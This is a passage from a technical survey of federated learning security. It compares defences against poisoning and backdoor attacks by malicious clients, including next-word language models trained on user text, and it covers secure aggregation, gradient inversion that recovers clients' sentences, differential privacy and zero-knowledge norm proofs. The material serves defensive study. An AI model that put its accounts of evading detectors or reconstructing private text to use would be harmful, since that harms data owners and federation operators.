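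Excluding honest updates can lower accuracy. In Abed and colleagues' comparison, LBFL, an earlier system in which clients judge updates by retraining them on their own data, excluded 81% of honest updates when the data were uneven and nobody was attacking. It reached 70.98% accuracy, compared with 77.57% for plain averaging.

Overall accuracy can hide much of the loss. In one trimmed-mean test, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% with balanced classes, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 27%.

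### How many malicious clients should a server expect?

Some researchers think the usual experiments exaggerate the threat. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that attackers in real federations can control only a small share of clients, and that simple defences that need little computation are enough to stop them. If they are right, detectors are less necessary, and most of the clients that detectors flag are likely to be honest.

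Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, later tested the argument on a larger scale. They trained a next-word model on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, with 50 users in each round. An attack by 20% of the clients did serious damage, but an attacker would have to control more than 60,000 devices to carry it out. When less than 5% of the clients were malicious, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging.

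Sampling helps explain this. If 1% of clients are malicious, a random group of 50 contains none about 60% of the time. When one appears, it has only a fiftieth of the weight.

This result covers only one attack, so it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe. The evidence is better for a simple limit such as norm clipping, which stopped the backdoor in Sun and colleagues' tests once they had found the right bound.

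Having fewer malicious clients may help less against backdoors than against attacks on overall accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 48% on MNIST, the success rates of three backdoor attacks rose by between about 4% and 37%. The attack with the smallest change used rare inputs, so its success depended little on the number of attackers. But even 10% is far more than the share assumed in the production argument, so the test doesn't show what happens at 0.1%.

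The argument is weaker for small federations. An attacker needs thousands of phones to control 1% of a keyboard app's users, but one compromised hospital in a federation of ten is 10% of the clients, and it can take part in every round.

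## How much do trusted data and a record of past rounds add?

Most of the detectors in those tests compare clients with one another, so the result for one client depends on which others take part. If the server has a reference dataset (a small dataset it trusts), it can also compare a client's update with one it computes itself, or run the client's model on real examples. If it keeps a record of past rounds, it can compare a client's behaviour with that client's earlier behaviour.

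### Scoring updates against the server's own

FLTrust, the rule that coped best with uneven data in the FLPoison benchmark, has the server train alongside the clients. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, set out four steps for each round:

1. The server trains the current model on its reference dataset, using the clients' recipe, and obtains its own update $g_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, $s_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, g_0))$.
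3. It rescales every client's update to the norm of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

The combined update is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

Suppose the server's own update in the toy round is (4, 3). A scores 0.96, B scores 1 and C scores 0. All three updates already have norm 5, so the result is about (3.51, 3.49). C's reported sample count has no effect, and C would gain nothing by multiplying its update by ten. But the server discards C's update whether C is malicious or holds rare data that the reference dataset lacks.

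If the server's data had resembled C's and produced (−3, 4), the scores would have been 1 for C, 0.28 for A and 0 for B, and the result would have been about (−1.69, 4). The clients sent the same updates in both cases, so the choice of reference data alone determines whether the first parameter goes up or down.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority. Every update that it keeps lies within 90 degrees of the server's own and has the same norm, so the combined update always goes partly in the server's direction. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the final model and the best one that holds for any number of malicious clients. They assume that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the reference data and every client's data come from one distribution. The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $d$ parameters and $m$ reference examples. With 1.7 million parameters and 100 examples,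 that factor is about 130, so the theorem offers little assurance for a network of that size.

The experiments are more encouraging. With 100 reference images, unevenly divided MNIST data and 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate was at most 6% under five attacks, including one designed to defeat it. Plain averaging had a 4% error rate with no attack. A model trained only on the server's 100 images had a 21% error rate, so a dataset can be too small to train a good model but still be useful for judging updates.

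Cao and colleagues also tested one backdoor attack, which succeeded at most 3% of the time on any of their six datasets. FLPoison's wider set of targeted attacks succeeded far more often on CIFAR-10, so the low figure does not apply to backdoors in general.

### When the reference data are skewed

Cao and colleagues tested how representative the reference data must be by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. The table shows the resulting error rates in per cent. Each dataset has ten classes, so a 10% share is balanced and random guessing gives a 90% error rate.

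| Data and attack | 10% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
| MNIST, tailored attack | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, tailored attack | 14 | 16 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, tailored attack | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

Moderate skew did little harm. At 60%, however, the Fashion-MNIST model seemed to work without an attack but was no better than guessing under one, so an operator who tested the reference data only without an attack would not have noticed the problem. At 80%, training on CIFAR-10 failed even with no malicious clients.

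Real reference data can be skewed in ways that are harder to measure than class shares. Cao and colleagues mention that Google has employees type with Gboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction. Employees can supply clean text, but probably not in every dialect Gboard's users write in.

Some newer methods are designed to require less of the reference data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) combines filtering with training on the server's data. It builds on a method designed for a small server dataset that may not closely resemble the clients' data. In SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server generates a dataset for detection instead of collecting one.

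### Testing what the updated model does

The server can also add a client's update to the current model and measure the loss on the reference data. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes an early version, in which the server compares each client's model with one built from all the other clients' updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) proposes ranking the clients by this loss and using only those with the lowest. This method requires only one honest client per round, but the server must be able to trust its loss function completely.

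For small updates, a loss test gives nearly the same verdict as FLTrust. If $F_S$ is the loss on the server's data,

$$F_S(w + \Delta) \approx F_S(w) + \nabla F_S(w) \cdot \Delta$$

When the server takes one gradient step, $g_0$ points along $-\nabla F_S(w)$. A small update therefore lowers the server's loss if its cosine with $g_0$ is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative. In the toy round, with a learning rate of 1, moving the model 1% of the way along each client's update would change the loss by about −0.24 for A, −0.25 for B and 0 for C, so C does badly on this test too. The loss test has an advantage with longer updates, because it measures the loss where the model ends up and can detect a step that goes too far in a good direction.

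*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) combines loss tests with a record of recent rounds to detect attackers who poison only some of the time. The method assumes that every honest client's model will have a loss at least 1% lower than the previous global model's. The server uses a sigmoid to convert each client's shortfall from that target to a number between 0 and 1, then averages the last five results to estimate the probability that the client is compromised. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make the best models look the most suspicious, but the text makes the intended direction clear.) The server then adjusts the clients' weights to reduce the expected loss on its own data.

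The probabilities separate clients only weakly. If the previous loss was 0.5, a client whose model lowers it to 0.4 gets a probability of about 0.48 for that round, and one whose model raises it to 0.6 gets about 0.53. Most of the separation must therefore come from adjusting the weights.

The experiments used ten clients, 50 rounds and 1,000 reference images. On MNIST, StratFL's accuracy stayed above 99% until more than 70% of clients were malicious, whereas accuracy with the median and the trimmed mean collapsed at 50%. FLTrust did better than StratFL when the share of malicious clients was highest. Twarakavi and Nadendla attribute this to FLTrust's training on the server, which they call an unreasonable assumption in most deployments, but StratFL's server also needs trusted data. StratFL's errors in identifying malicious clients were small, but they were largest when only one of the ten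 clients was malicious, which is the most likely case in a federation of hospitals.

A bigger concern is the premise that an honest client's model never does worse than the previous global model. In the ten-hospital example, suppose nine hospitals have a loss of $x^2/2$ and an honest tenth has a loss of $x^2/2 - 10x$. The best shared model is then at $x = 1$. Suppose also that training has reached this point, the learning rate is 0.5, and the server's data resemble those of the nine.

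| Client | Local model after one step | Loss on the server's data, previously 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The tenth | 5.5 | 15.125 |

StratFL would count this round against the tenth hospital, even though the average of the ten local models is exactly 1 and the model would drift away from the best solution without that hospital. Local models can be worse than the global one and still average to a good one, which is much of the reason for averaging them.

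Twarakavi and Nadendla assigned the images to clients at random, so each client had a fair sample of all the classes. Their results therefore do not test the premise on uneven data. Even when clients have similar data, the 1% margin becomes a problem late in training, because models from honest clients stop passing once the loss on the reference data levels off.

### Comparing a client with its own past

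FLDetector, one of the defences that Khan and colleagues re-tested, needs no reference data. It checks whether a client's gradient changes as it should when the shared model moves. *FLDetector* (2022) gives the prediction for client $i$ in round $t$ as

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is an estimate of the loss's curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server estimates $H$ from the combined updates of recent rounds and uses the same estimate for every client. It averages each client's prediction errors over ten rounds. If the averages form more than one group, it splits the clients in two, removes those with the larger errors and restarts training.

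Predicting a client's next gradient from its last one can clear a client that the median would ignore. The tenth hospital's gradient is $x - 10$ and the curvature is 1 everywhere. When the model moves from 0 to 1, the server predicts −10 + 1 = −9, and the hospital sends −9, so its behaviour is consistent even though its data are unusual. Now suppose a client with the loss $x^2/2$ reverses its gradients. When the model moves from 2 to 1, that client sends −2 and then −1, but the server predicts −3 for the second round.

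Differences in curvature cause false alarms. In the earlier example, all ten hospitals are honest and agree on the best model, but the tenth's loss is ten times as steep, so the average curvature is 1.9. If the model moves from 0 to 0.5, the prediction is off by 0.45 for each of the first nine hospitals and by 4.05 for the tenth.

A false loss can produce updates as consistent as those from a true one. A malicious client that answers as if its loss were $x^2/2 - 10x$ fits the predictions made for it as well as an honest hospital with that loss would. The same is true of a client that trains faithfully on wrong labels, which is presumably why *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* expresses doubt that consistency checks work against data poisoning. FLDetector's theorem covers only IID data and clients that reverse their updates in every round.

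Tests of FLDetector conflict, and its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Its designers tested it on FEMNIST with 300 clients, 28% of them malicious. It found every malicious client in all 16 combinations of attack and aggregation rule, and wrongly flagged between 0 and 20% of the honest ones. Khan and colleagues found that it missed every malicious client on the same dataset. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that it was inaccurate in many cases, and attributes this to differences between clients' data.

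Even a detector that finds most malicious clients may not stop an attack. In one of its designers' MNIST tests with plain averaging, FLDetector removed 25 of 28 malicious clients, along with about 16 of 72 honest ones. The backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, because a single remaining attacker can control a plain average.

A record is also only as reliable as the data in it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) proposes tracking the training losses that clients report, and treating a sudden jump as a sign of poisoning and a flat line as a sign of free-riding. Because clients supply these numbers themselves, a smooth series doesn't show that a client's actual losses were smooth.

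### How much can a reputation prove?

Flags from several rounds can be much stronger evidence than a flag from one. The detector from the earlier example catches 90% of malicious clients and flags 5% of honest ones. In a federation where 1% of clients are malicious, a client that it flags once has a 15% chance of being malicious. If the detector's errors were independent from round to round, that chance would rise to 77% for a client flagged in two rounds out of two, and to 98% for one flagged in three out of three.

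The errors are not independent across rounds when the client's data causes them. A hospital with rare cases stands out in every round for the same reason, so a third flag adds almost no evidence to the first. FoolsGold's running totals have the same limitation.

Many clients also take part too rarely to build up a record. In Khan and colleagues' Stack Overflow experiment, the server drew 50 of 342,477 users per round, so a given user would be drawn about once in 6,850 rounds. In FLDetector's experiments, every client took part in every round, which is realistic for a group of hospitals but not for phones. If a phone returns after thousands of rounds, its last update is a poor basis for predicting the next.

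Honest clients' data can change too. If the tenth hospital stops treating most of its unusual patients and its loss becomes $x^2/2 - 4x$, its gradient at $x = 1$ goes from −9 to −3, so a prediction based on its old data is wrong by 6. A new scanner or a new keyboard language could have a similar effect.

If the server discounts old rounds to allow for such changes, it also discounts past misconduct. The FLDetector paper simulated clients that attacked for 50 rounds out of every 100. Their suspicion scores rose quickly during the attacks and fell back to the level of honest clients when the attacks stopped, though the detector would have caught them about ten rounds into the first attack. Good conduct early on is weak reassurance in any case. Wei and colleagues report that later honest training largely repaired the damage from poisoning that stopped early, while poisoning in the last 60 of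 200 rounds did more harm to the final model.

A reputation belongs to an account, so a banned attacker may be able to open a new account and return with a clean record if the server trusts newcomers. Distrusting newcomers penalises honest ones, and nearly all clients in a large federation of phones are newcomers. In a federation of hospitals, contracts make new identities hard to obtain. Elsewhere, the server may need evidence from outside the training, such as network addresses or social connections, to recognise a returning attacker. Using that evidence conflicts with letting clients send updates anonymously.

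### Repairing the model after detection

By the time a server has enough evidence to remove a client, the client may already have damaged the model. Returning to an earlier version is risky if the server doesn't know when the attack began. Retraining from the start is safer, but the remaining clients have to repeat all their work.

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses the server's records to avoid most of that work. The server restarts training without the clients it has identified as malicious. In most rounds, it estimates each remaining client's update instead of asking for a new one. It takes the update the client sent in the same round of the original training and corrects it for the difference between the old model and the new one. The correction has the same form as FLDetector's prediction, except that each client has its own curvature estimate. The clients compute real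 updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimated update looks abnormally large.

In a test on MNIST with 40 of 100 clients malicious, the original backdoor always worked. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with an ordinary error rate of 7%. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. Reusing the old updates without any new ones produced models little better than guessing.

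Cao, Jia and colleagues found that FedRecover usually matched full retraining even when the list of malicious clients contained errors. Both methods started from the same wrong list, so this result is compatible with the weak recovery that Khan and colleagues saw after poor detection.

The records take a lot of storage and are sensitive. For a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, storing the updates of even a small image network would take about 100 terabytes. Anyone who broke into the server after training could try gradient inversion on every stored update. The remaining clients must also be available to train again, which is easier to arrange with hospitals than with phones.

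A server can also use trusted data to repair a model by training it further on clean examples. In the FedRecover experiments, this method needed about 1,000 images to match FedRecover on MNIST, ten times as many as FLTrust used to judge updates. It worked much less well when the images were unrepresentative.

### What the reference data never exercise

Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, and $x_3$ is 0 in every reference example. Changing $w_3$ doesn't affect the predictions on those examples, so no loss test on them can detect the change. FLTrust would lower the client's score, because the server's own update has a 0 in that position. If the server computes (4, 3, 0) and a client sends (4, 3, 5), the client's score is 0.71 instead of 1, but it is the same whether $x_3$ marks a rare disease or triggers a backdoor.

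One example of the bad behaviour can help a great deal. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, uses an input that the attacker targeted to trace malicious clients after an attack. It identified them almost perfectly in every experiment. However, a version that used only the targeted input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, so the server needs something to compare that input with. Somebody also has to discover the model's mistake first.

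A server could try to close the gap by collecting more varied reference data in advance. For common cases this may be easy, since people can label 100 digits in an afternoon. For the rare cases that detectors misjudge most often, the server would need examples of the same rare disease or dialect, and only a few clients may have them. If hospitals could lawfully pool enough of those records to check one another's updates, they could probably train on the pooled records directly and would have much less need for a federation.

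## What can the server still see when updates are masked or noised?

So far, the server has been able to see every client's update, which lets it look for poisoning but also reconstruct training examples. A federation can protect its clients by hiding each update behind a random mask, adding random noise to it, or both.

### How the masks cancel

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for phones that may drop out at any moment. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

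In the toy round, A's first entry is 3 and B's is 4. If their mask is 52, A sends 3 + 52 = 55 and B sends 4 − 52 = −48. The server adds the two messages and gets 7, the true sum.

The arithmetic also wraps around, like a clock. If it wraps at 100, B's −48 becomes 52. Without wrapping, a message of 102 would tell the server that the client's entry was at least 3, because no mask exceeds 99. With wrapping, every message from 0 to 99 is equally likely whatever the entry is. With all three clients and both parameters, the round looks like this:

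| Client | Update | Masks | Message, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | + (52, 17) + (81, 66) | (36, 87) |
| B | (4, 3) | − (52, 17) + (30, 95) | (82, 81) |
| C | (−3, 4) | − (81, 66) − (30, 95) | (86, 43) |
| Sum | (4, 11) | (0, 0) | (204, 211), which wraps to (4, 11) |

A real mask has to be as long as the update, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a mask. If C drops out after A and B have added their masks, the masks they share with C no longer cancel. Each client therefore gives the others encrypted pieces of its secret in advance, and the server can rebuild C's masks from enough of these pieces. But C's message might only be late, and the server could then unmask it. To prevent this, every client adds a second mask of its own. For any one client, the others will reveal pieces of the pairwise secret or of the second mask, but never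 both.

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Dropouts increase the server's computing time. With 500 clients and 100,000 numbers, it rose from 2 seconds to 143 when 30% of clients dropped out.

The protection also depends on the other clients being real. A dishonest server could invent B and C, subtract their contributions and be left with A's update. The stronger version of the protocol therefore needs a registry of client identities that the server can't forge. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) still listed scalable defences against invented clients as an open problem.

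Google has used secure aggregation to train Gboard language models and Android's text selection, although its newer Gboard system uploads encrypted examples instead. Google still uses secure aggregation for statistics. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its new protocol for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small committees of phones hold the hints needed to decrypt the total. The sums measure how well the safety models work on people's phones. Because these sums are not model updates, the deployment is evidence that the cryptography works at scale, but not that anyone trains large models this way.

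### What the server loses

When updates are masked, the server can't compute the norm of any client's update or the cosine similarity between any two. Krum, the median, FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust all need the individual vectors, so none of them can run in its usual form. The server can still see which clients took part and when, and it can test the new model on reference data. In the toy round, it has the sum (4, 11), which infinitely many sets of three updates could produce.

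The protocol can hide sample counts too. Each client multiplies its gradient by its count and attaches the count as one more masked number. Before masking, A's numbers are (300, 400, 100), B's are (400, 300, 100) and C's are (−600, 800, 200). The sum is (100, 1500, 400), and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the usual weighted average, (0.25, 3.75). If C claims 1,800 examples instead of 200, the sum becomes (−4700, 7900, 2000), which distorts the average exactly as it did without masks. The server can see the total count of 2,000 but not the individual counts, so it can't tell which client inflated the total or cap that client's count.

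The protocol also doesn't check that an update is reasonable. Bonawitz and colleagues expect a server to notice an obviously malformed sum and repeat the round with other clients, but they concede that a client that only doubled its values could be hard to detect. If C did so in the toy round, the unweighted sum would change from (4, 11) to (1, 15), which looks no stranger.

In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz say they know of only two robust methods that work with masked updates. In both, clients send only the sign of each entry, so the sum is a vote on whether to raise or lower each parameter. Sending only signs slows training, and a client can cast extra votes by masking a larger number unless something prevents it.

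A server could also run secure aggregation in small groups and compare the group sums, much as bucketing compares group averages. This would recover some evidence of malicious clients, but with groups of five, a suspicious sum would implicate all five clients even if only one was malicious. Smaller groups would narrow the suspicion but expose each client's data more.

### Text recovered from a sum

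The sum of several clients' gradients is the gradient of one batch containing all their examples, so gradient inversion can still work on it, although the batch may be very large. But the vocabulary check used in several earlier text attacks fails once the batch has more tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the number of entries in a token's vector).

Shrikanth and colleagues got past that limit, exactly recovering up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The observer in their experiments is a participating client that follows the protocol. It receives the shared model before and after the round, calculates the average gradient from the difference, and subtracts its own contribution. Masks can't prevent this because every client needs the new model. A server behind secure aggregation would have almost the same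 information.

The attack first lists the tokens that the clients used and assembles them into candidate sentences. It then computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether that gradient appears in the average, at a consistent strength, for several of the sentence's tokens. It subtracts the confirmed sentences' gradients from the average and searches the remainder again. In one test, four clients each held 32 short passages from film reviews. The first pass found 51 of the 128 passages, and seven more passes found another 49, with no false ones.

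Adding clients reduced recovery about as much as enlarging their batches did. With 512 passages in the average, the attack recovered 43.2% when the extra passages came from more clients and 40.8% when they came from bigger batches. So masking protects a client roughly as well as mixing its examples into a larger batch would. Recovery fell towards zero in the largest averages, of up to 65,536 tokens. A few hospitals fine-tuning on short notes resemble the successful tests much more closely than a Gboard round with 6,500 phones does.

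The setting also favours the attacker because clients train the whole model, not an adapter, and send raw gradients from a single step. Shrikanth and colleagues report that varying the number of local steps made no difference, but their derivation covers only the raw gradient. The full attack also needs a model in which two parts of each layer work in parallel. On GPT-2, which lacks this design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, but only 38 were exact.

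Clipping the gradients didn't reduce recovery at all, whereas random noise stopped it completely at every strength tested.

### Solving for individual clients

The text attack doesn't show which client wrote a sentence. Sums from several rounds can help identify the client, because different clients take part each time. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that secure aggregation, unlike differential privacy, sets no overall limit on leakage.

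Suppose A, B and C would send the same updates in every round, and only two of them take part each time:

$$A + B = (7, 7), \qquad A + C = (0, 8), \qquad B + C = (1, 7)$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $2A = (6, 8)$, so A's update is (3, 4). The server can find B's and C's updates the same way, without removing any masks.

In general, let $P_{r,i}$ be 1 if client $i$ took part in round $r$ and 0 otherwise. The server knows these numbers and the sum $b_r$ for each round, so it has the equations

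$$b_r = \sum_i P_{r,i}\,\bar{\Delta}_i + \text{error}_r$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_i$ is client $i$'s average update over time. The error is there because real updates change from round to round. The server looks for the averages that fit all the equations best.

With a million parameters, small errors in every entry can add up, so Kerkouche and colleagues solve for a single score per client. They simulate updates with and without some property, using separate data that resemble the clients', and train a classifier that scores each update by a weighted sum of its entries. If the score is twice the first entry minus the second, A scores 2, B scores 5 and C scores −10, for a total of −3. The sum of their updates, (4, 11), also scores −3. The server can therefore compute the total score from the masked round and solve for the individual scores.

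The method, PROLIN, was tested on three image datasets with 50 clients, ten of which took part in each of 300 rounds. Five clients had the property to be detected. In one set of tests, the property was having a particular image in the training data. In the others, it was misbehaviour, either sending the reversed update or training to increase the loss. PROLIN's F1 score was at least 0.69 in every scenario, and misbehaviour was easier to detect than the presence of a particular image.

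So masks don't hide all evidence of malicious clients. But the server in these tests had 5,000 or 6,000 suitable images of its own, the clients' data were evenly mixed, and malicious clients misbehaved every time they took part. Kerkouche and colleagues left backdoor attacks for later work and expected irregular misbehaviour to be harder to trace to a client.

The pattern of participation matters just as much. Any such method needs at least as many rounds as there are clients, and PROLIN needed about twice that number. For the Japanese model that Google trained on its older Gboard system, a server would have had 3,000 equations, one per round, for 8.5 million phones. Hospitals are few enough for this to work, but if all of them take part in every round, the server gets the same equation each time and can't separate their contributions. If one hospital misses some rounds, the server can start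 to estimate its contribution from the difference between rounds with and without it.

### How much noise hides an update

Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one client. For two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it requires that for every set of possible outcomes

$$\Pr[\text{outcome with the client}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without the client}] + \delta$$

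and the same with the two cases exchanged. A client can achieve this on its own by clipping its update and then adding independent random noise to every parameter before sending it.

If the noise has standard deviation $s$, each squared noise entry averages $s^2$. Over $d$ parameters these add up to $s^2d$, so the noise has a norm of about $s\sqrt{d}$. In a large model it is nearly perpendicular to the true update $u$, and the noised update therefore has a norm of about $\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2 + s^2d}$. Its cosine similarity with the true one is about

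$$\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert u \rVert^2 + s^2 d}}$$

The table applies this to a model with a million parameters and true updates of norm 1. The last column shows the cosine between the noisy updates of two clients whose true updates have a cosine of 0.96, like A's and B's. Both updates are noisy, so their cosine falls faster, to $0.96/(1 + s^2d)$.

| Noise per parameter, $s$ | Norm after noise | Cosine with the true update | Expected cosine of the two clients |
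|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A detector with a fixed threshold would fail well before the last row, but one that allowed for the noise could work a little further down the table. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.0095 is still a detectable sign of agreement, while 0.0001 is not.

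Norm limits also become weaker. With $s = 0.01$, an honest client's message has a norm of about 10, so the server has to accept messages with ten times the norm of the true updates. It can't tell from the norm alone how much of a message is noise.

Strong privacy requires far more noise than the table shows. For updates of norm at most 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the standard formula that Bonawitz and colleagues give sets $s$ to about 19. The noise then has a norm of about 19,000, and the cosine between the noisy message and the true update is about 0.00005. An individual message would be almost useless for reconstructing data or detecting poisoning. Even the average of 1,024 such messages would contain noise with a norm of about 600.

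Combining noise with secure aggregation, known as distributed differential privacy, preserves more accuracy. If the server sees only the sum of 1,024 updates, only the sum has to be noisy enough. When clients add noise independently, the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of clients, so each client can add 1/32 as much, and the noise in the average falls from about 600 to 19. Rounds with more clients reduce it further. Google used this method for Android's text-selection models, but Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. Google relied on tests of what the models had memorised.

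Alternatively, the server can add the noise itself after combining the updates, but clients then have to trust it to do so. Google trained more than thirty Gboard models this way, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69.

| Arrangement | What the server receives | Evidence about one client's update |
|---|---|---|
| Server adds noise to the average | Every update, without noise | All of it |
| Each client adds strong noise | Every update, mostly noise | Almost none |
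| Secure aggregation | The exact sum | Only what several sums imply |
| Secure aggregation and client noise | A noisy sum | Less still |

### Privacy against detection

Secure aggregation prevents the server from examining individual updates for signs of poisoning, as *CQSA* (2026) notes. PROLIN shows the same conflict between detecting poisoning and protecting privacy, because the calculation that finds a saboteur among the hospitals can also find the hospital that holds a particular patient's record. According to Kerkouche and colleagues, differential privacy would block this calculation, with some loss of accuracy. The server then couldn't use it to find saboteurs either.

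The server arguably needs less evidence if no client can do much damage. Clipping limits what a client adds to each round, and differential privacy limits the client's effect on the whole of training. Suppose a backdoor would appear in 1% of training runs if a certain malicious client did not take part. With $\varepsilon = 0.994$ and a negligible $\delta$, that client can raise the rate to at most 2.7%, whatever it sends and even if the server never detects it.

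This protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. Five cooperating clients multiply $\varepsilon$ by five, which raises the limit in the example above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. The limit is also above 100% for a single client at $\varepsilon = 13.69$. The real effect may be much smaller, as in the tests where clipping and a little noise stopped a backdoor, but the guarantee no longer ensures this.

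The reply also assumes that every update has been clipped. A server that sees the updates can clip them itself, but under secure aggregation the clients do the clipping, and a malicious client can skip it. The server would then need proof that the hidden update is within the clipping limit, or hardware that both sides trust. Google's newer Gboard system runs the training inside such hardware, so a phone can still supply false text but can't submit a made-up update. In principle, a detector could run there too and show the operator only which clients it flagged. Even that would reveal something, since clients with unusual data are the most likely to be flagged.

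Limits on a client's influence restrict good and bad influence alike. If only the tenth hospital treats a rare disease, a model that would be nearly the same without that hospital can't have learned much about the disease.

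## Which claims about an update can be proved to the server?

Masking an update also hides whether the client clipped it, so C could submit (−30, 40) as easily as (−3, 4). C can attach a cryptographic proof that the hidden update is within the limit. Other kinds of evidence cover more of what a client did. The table lists four claims a client might want to support, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Available evidence | What the server has to trust |
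|---|---|---|
| The hidden update meets a condition, such as a norm limit | A zero-knowledge proof about the update | The mathematics behind the proof |
| The client ran the prescribed training on data it had fixed in advance | A proof of training, a repeat of some steps, or a report from trusted hardware | The mathematics, the people who repeat the steps, or the hardware's maker |
| The data came from a given source | The source's digital signature | The source, and whoever guards its signing key |
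| The data are true | None from cryptography | People or records outside the training |

Since honest training can also produce a long update, a server may want proof of the norm as well as of the training.

### Committing to a hidden number

A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. To commit to an entry $w$, the client picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$$c = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public values from a group in which multiplying is easy but working out an exponent is practically impossible. The random $r$ keeps $c$ from revealing anything about $w$. The client also can't change its mind, because finding a different $w$ and $r$ that give the same $c$ is infeasible. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so the server can add up numbers it can't see.

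A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about hidden numbers is true and reveals nothing else about them. In one of the simplest such proofs, C proves that it knows the number inside a commitment. Suppose C has committed to −3, and the arithmetic wraps around at 101. C picks a random mask, say 52, and commits to that too. The server replies with a random challenge, say 7. C answers with 52 + 7 × (−3) = 31, along with the same combination of the random numbers in its two commitments. The server combines the two commitments in the same way and checks that the result is a commitment to 31.

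The answer reveals nothing about −3, because every mask was equally likely. A client that didn't know the committed number could prepare an answer to one challenge but would fail the others, and real systems have too many possible challenges for it to guess the right one. In practice, the client usually derives the challenge from a hash (a short fingerprint) of its own messages, so it can send the whole proof at once.

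### Proving that a hidden norm is below 6

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, combine such proofs with secure aggregation. C's update (−3, 4) has norm 5. If the limit is 6, the proof goes as follows:

1. C commits to −3 and 4, using its secure-aggregation masks as the random numbers.
2. C commits to the squares, 9 and 16, and proves that each is the square of the matching entry.
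3. C proves that both entries lie between −6 and 6.
4. The server multiplies the commitments to the squares, which gives a commitment to 25. C proves that this total is below 36.

The third step is necessary because of the wrapping. The update (10, 1) has a squared norm of 101, which wraps to 0, so the update would pass the last test. The range check rejects the 10. Whole-number entries that pass it are at most 5 in size, so the sum of their squares is at most 50 and can't wrap.

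The server learns that C's norm is below 6, but not that it is 5 or which way the update points. The masks still cancel when the server multiplies all the clients' commitments, so it can recover the sum of the updates.

The server can ask clients for their norms and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove the norms they report, as long as most clients are honest. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, this limit blocked backdoors aimed at common inputs without slowing training.

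### What norm proofs cost

A client took 5.5 seconds on a 16-processor cloud machine to prove that each of 8,192 entries was within a limit, and the server checked the proof in 0.57 seconds. A general-purpose proof system took 610 seconds for the same job. It also needed a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from secret numbers and must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

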